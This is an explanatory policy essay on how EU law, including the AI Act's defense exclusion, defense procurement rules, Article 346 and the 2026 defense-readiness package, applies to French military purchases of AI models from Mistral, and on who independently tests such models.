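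Suppose an army lends the police its software for finding people in drone footage, so that they can look for suspects at a weekend festival. Under the recital, even temporary use for law enforcement makes a military system subject to the Act, and the police must make sure it complies. If the software recognizes faces, strict rules on biometric identification would apply, including a near-total ban on police use in real time in public places. The police would also need documents that the army's supplier never had to write or that are classified.

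It isn't always clear whether a use falls under the AI Act's exclusion for defense and national security. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, France put soldiers on patrol in its railway stations, and software that helps them spot a suspect could serve defense, national security or ordinary policing. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, published on Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou argues that national and public security are hard to separate in practice, and that the exclusion, which negotiators settled at the last stage of talks, conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. A future ruling could therefore narrow it.

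### A public model and a military version

The Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a chatbot or a targeting program, from the general-purpose model inside it. Its definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, cover both, but the military exclusion mentions only systems. The scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions "AI systems or AI models", so it is hard to argue that the drafters used "systems" to mean both.

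It seems fairly clear that Mistral's duties under the AI Act continue when an army buys a model that the company also sells to the public. Those duties began when Mistral put the model on the EU market, and Article 2(3) doesn't cancel them. Mistral also signed the Code of Practice, which commits it to outside evaluation if the model poses systemic risk, with some exceptions. French officers may therefore be using a model that outsiders have tested for dangerous capabilities but not for military tasks such as reading naval orders.

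A version made only for the military is harder to classify. Mistral has said it will fine-tune models on defense data, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. Read literally, the Act covers a military-only version, since Mistral would be supplying a model commercially for use in the EU. The Commission's guidelines also treat a provider's later training as part of the original model's lifecycle, which makes it hard to call a lightly fine-tuned version a separate product.

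France would have a good reply if the EU's AI Office asked for weights trained on classified reports. It would surely cite the opening of Article 2(3), which preserves member states' powers over national security. It would also be odd to exempt a targeting system but regulate the model inside it when no civilian will ever use that model. France probably has the better argument if the model was built from scratch for its forces, and a weaker one if it is a public model with some extra training. No court appears to have decided the question.

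If AMIAD did the fine-tuning itself, the Act would be even less likely to apply. The agency would probably use far too little computing power to become a provider, and even if it became one, it would keep the model for its own use rather than sell it.

### Directive 2009/81/EC and Article 346

Defense ministries still have to follow procurement law. Directive 2009/81/EC sets EU procedures for buying military equipment and for sensitive security purchases, such as those involving classified information. Other purchases, such as an ordinary office chatbot, may fall under the general 2014 directive. Under the 2009 directive, a company can offer a test report from a recognized outside body as evidence that its product meets the specifications, but its own technical file may be enough, so a buyer who wants an independent test has to ask for one.

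The directive does not apply to some purchases, including contracts for intelligence activities, purchases from another government, joint research and development programs between member states, and contracts where following the rules would force a country to reveal information essential to its security.

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a country withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It also lets a country take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. Governments use it to buy weapons directly from a chosen company without following EU tender rules.

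The treaty doesn't let a government do this for everything its military buys. In 2012, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a turntable that the Finnish military bought for electronic measurements. It held that a product with largely identical civilian uses qualifies only if its own characteristics show that it was specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes. A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to would probably fail that test, but a model retrained to control robots in combat might pass.

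France seems to be preparing to use this exception more often. On June 19, 2026, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defense AI an essential security interest, which allows exceptional purchasing procedures under European law. The announcement, Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), doesn't cite Article 346, but that article uses the phrase "essential interests of its security". Vautrin put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography, and expected some purchases to take weeks instead of months.

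The ministry defines defense AI as AI built into systems that make it possible to use or suppress force. Pendragon should qualify, while a tool for drafting contracts probably doesn't. France therefore plans to make its fastest purchases for the systems whose mistakes could do the most harm. A fast purchase can still be careful if the ministry tests the system before fielding it, but neither Article 346 nor the 2009 directive requires independent testing.

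### What the defense-readiness package changes

In June 2025 the Commission proposed Omnibus V, a package of laws to help Europe rearm by 2030. Negotiators agreed on the texts a year later, and Parliament approved them in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament supports new defence readiness measures* (2026). The member states' governments gave final approval on October 9, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026).

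The part on procurement amends the 2009 directive, so each country must write the changes into its own law. The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), includes these changes:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value at which the directive covers supplies and services | €443,000 | €2 million |
| Value at which it covers building works | €5.5 million | €10 million |
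| Normal maximum length of a framework agreement | 7 years | 10 years |
| Period for ordering similar services again without a new notice | 5 years | 7 years |

The Commission had asked for a threshold of €900,000 for supplies and services. The higher threshold matters for AI because software trials are often cheap. A ministry could spend €1.5 million trying a model at several headquarters without following the directive's procedures, though it would still have to respect general EU principles such as transparency and equal treatment.

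A ministry that has paid several companies to develop competing products can also buy one of the results without another competition, for up to 10 times the value of the research contract. The suppliers must be based in Europe and generally free of control from outside Europe, which favors Mistral over its American competitors. As with the US prototype agreements, the buyer can move from research to purchase without an independent test.

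Other changes make it easier to keep buying from the same company. A buyer can amend a contract without a new competition, whatever the value, if the original documents provided for the amendment. This is sensible for software, which is updated too often to hold a tender each time. But over a 10-year agreement a supplier could replace its model dozens of times, and the ministry would have to write a retesting requirement into the contract itself.

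The package also clarifies that a "crisis" can include a prolonged one that worsens with the geopolitical situation, which should make it easier to justify an urgent purchase without a public notice. Research projects that the EU manages and funds will count as joint programs, so later purchases that result from them can also stay outside the directive.

France sought European funding for Arcadia, a military AI program for command and control that involves Mistral, Thales and Safran, but the project was judged too French for the time being, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). If Arcadia later wins EU research funding, follow-on purchases might qualify for the exclusion.

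None of the agreed changes to thresholds, procedures or exclusions requires independent testing. More changes may come, because the Commission had planned a full revision of the 2009 directive for the third quarter of 2026, according to Legislative Train's *Simplifying defence and sensitive security procurement* (2026).

### Who tests for the French armed forces

Without an EU requirement, each country decides how to test what its forces buy. France's procurement agency, the DGA, manages major weapons programs and has its own test centers, where engineers check whether equipment meets technical requirements. Specialist units of the army, navy and air force then try it in more realistic conditions. A 2019 ministerial instruction set out how the weapons programs run.

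The DGA's engineers don't work for the manufacturer, and they know far more about weapons than most outside assessors would. But they work for the agency that buys the weapons, and the military units belong to the services that want them, so neither group is as independent of the buyers as DOT&E is in the US.

It is less clear who tests a model under the Mistral agreement, which gives staff access to software rather than ordering a weapon. AMIAD is the obvious candidate. According to the Ministère des Armées, its director answers to the minister through an executive committee that includes the chief of the defense staff and the head of the DGA. None of these officials is independent of the people who want the models.

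AMIAD also works closely with Mistral, with which it signed a memorandum of understanding in March 2025. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics, automation and embedded systems, along with work to turn key products into usable equipment. The June decision also made AMIAD responsible for speeding up AI purchases. Its staff may test Mistral's models rigorously, since French troops will depend on them, but they would still be judging products they had helped develop and had promised to deliver quickly.

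The agreement's signatories, duration and eligible users are public, but its cost is not. No evaluation of Mistral's models for military work appears to have been published. France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, is independent of the ministry and could examine the spending, but its auditors probably wouldn't test a model themselves. According to the Ministère des Armées' *L'IA enjeux de défense*, the ministry had counted more than 400 AI uses by early 2025. Some were only ideas and others were already in service, and the count doesn't show how many have been tested.

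The DGA is reviewing its contract clauses. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the DGA wants to force suppliers to build open systems that can take AI from start-ups and AMIAD. Open systems could help testers by letting them compare two models in the same system. They would also let the ministry swap in a new model after testing.

### Why the EU left defense out

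Recital 24 justifies the exclusion by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. A law that let the EU inspect a targeting system might therefore have been struck down in court or rejected during negotiations.

Secrecy is another reason for the military exemption. The Act relies on documentation, registration and regulators who can demand access, and a file describing when a missile's AI fails would be very useful to an enemy. That is a strong reason not to publish the file but a weaker reason to forgo independent testing, because a country can give testers security clearances and keep their reports secret, as the US does with some of DOT&E's work.

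The part of the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* also treats public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI used in lethal force and other military activities. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds France, requires a country that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. A serious review of an AI weapon would need test data, because whether an attack is lawful can depend on how often the system mistakes a civilian for a soldier.

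Critics reply that weapon reviews don't fill the gap, and the wording of Article 36 supports their case. Each country reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results. The article doesn't specify a test method, an acceptable error rate, or whether a new model version needs a new review. It covers weapons and the means and methods of warfare, which may not include a chatbot that summarizes intelligence, even if an officer uses the summary to choose a target. A review also assesses whether a weapon is lawful, which doesn't establish that it works.
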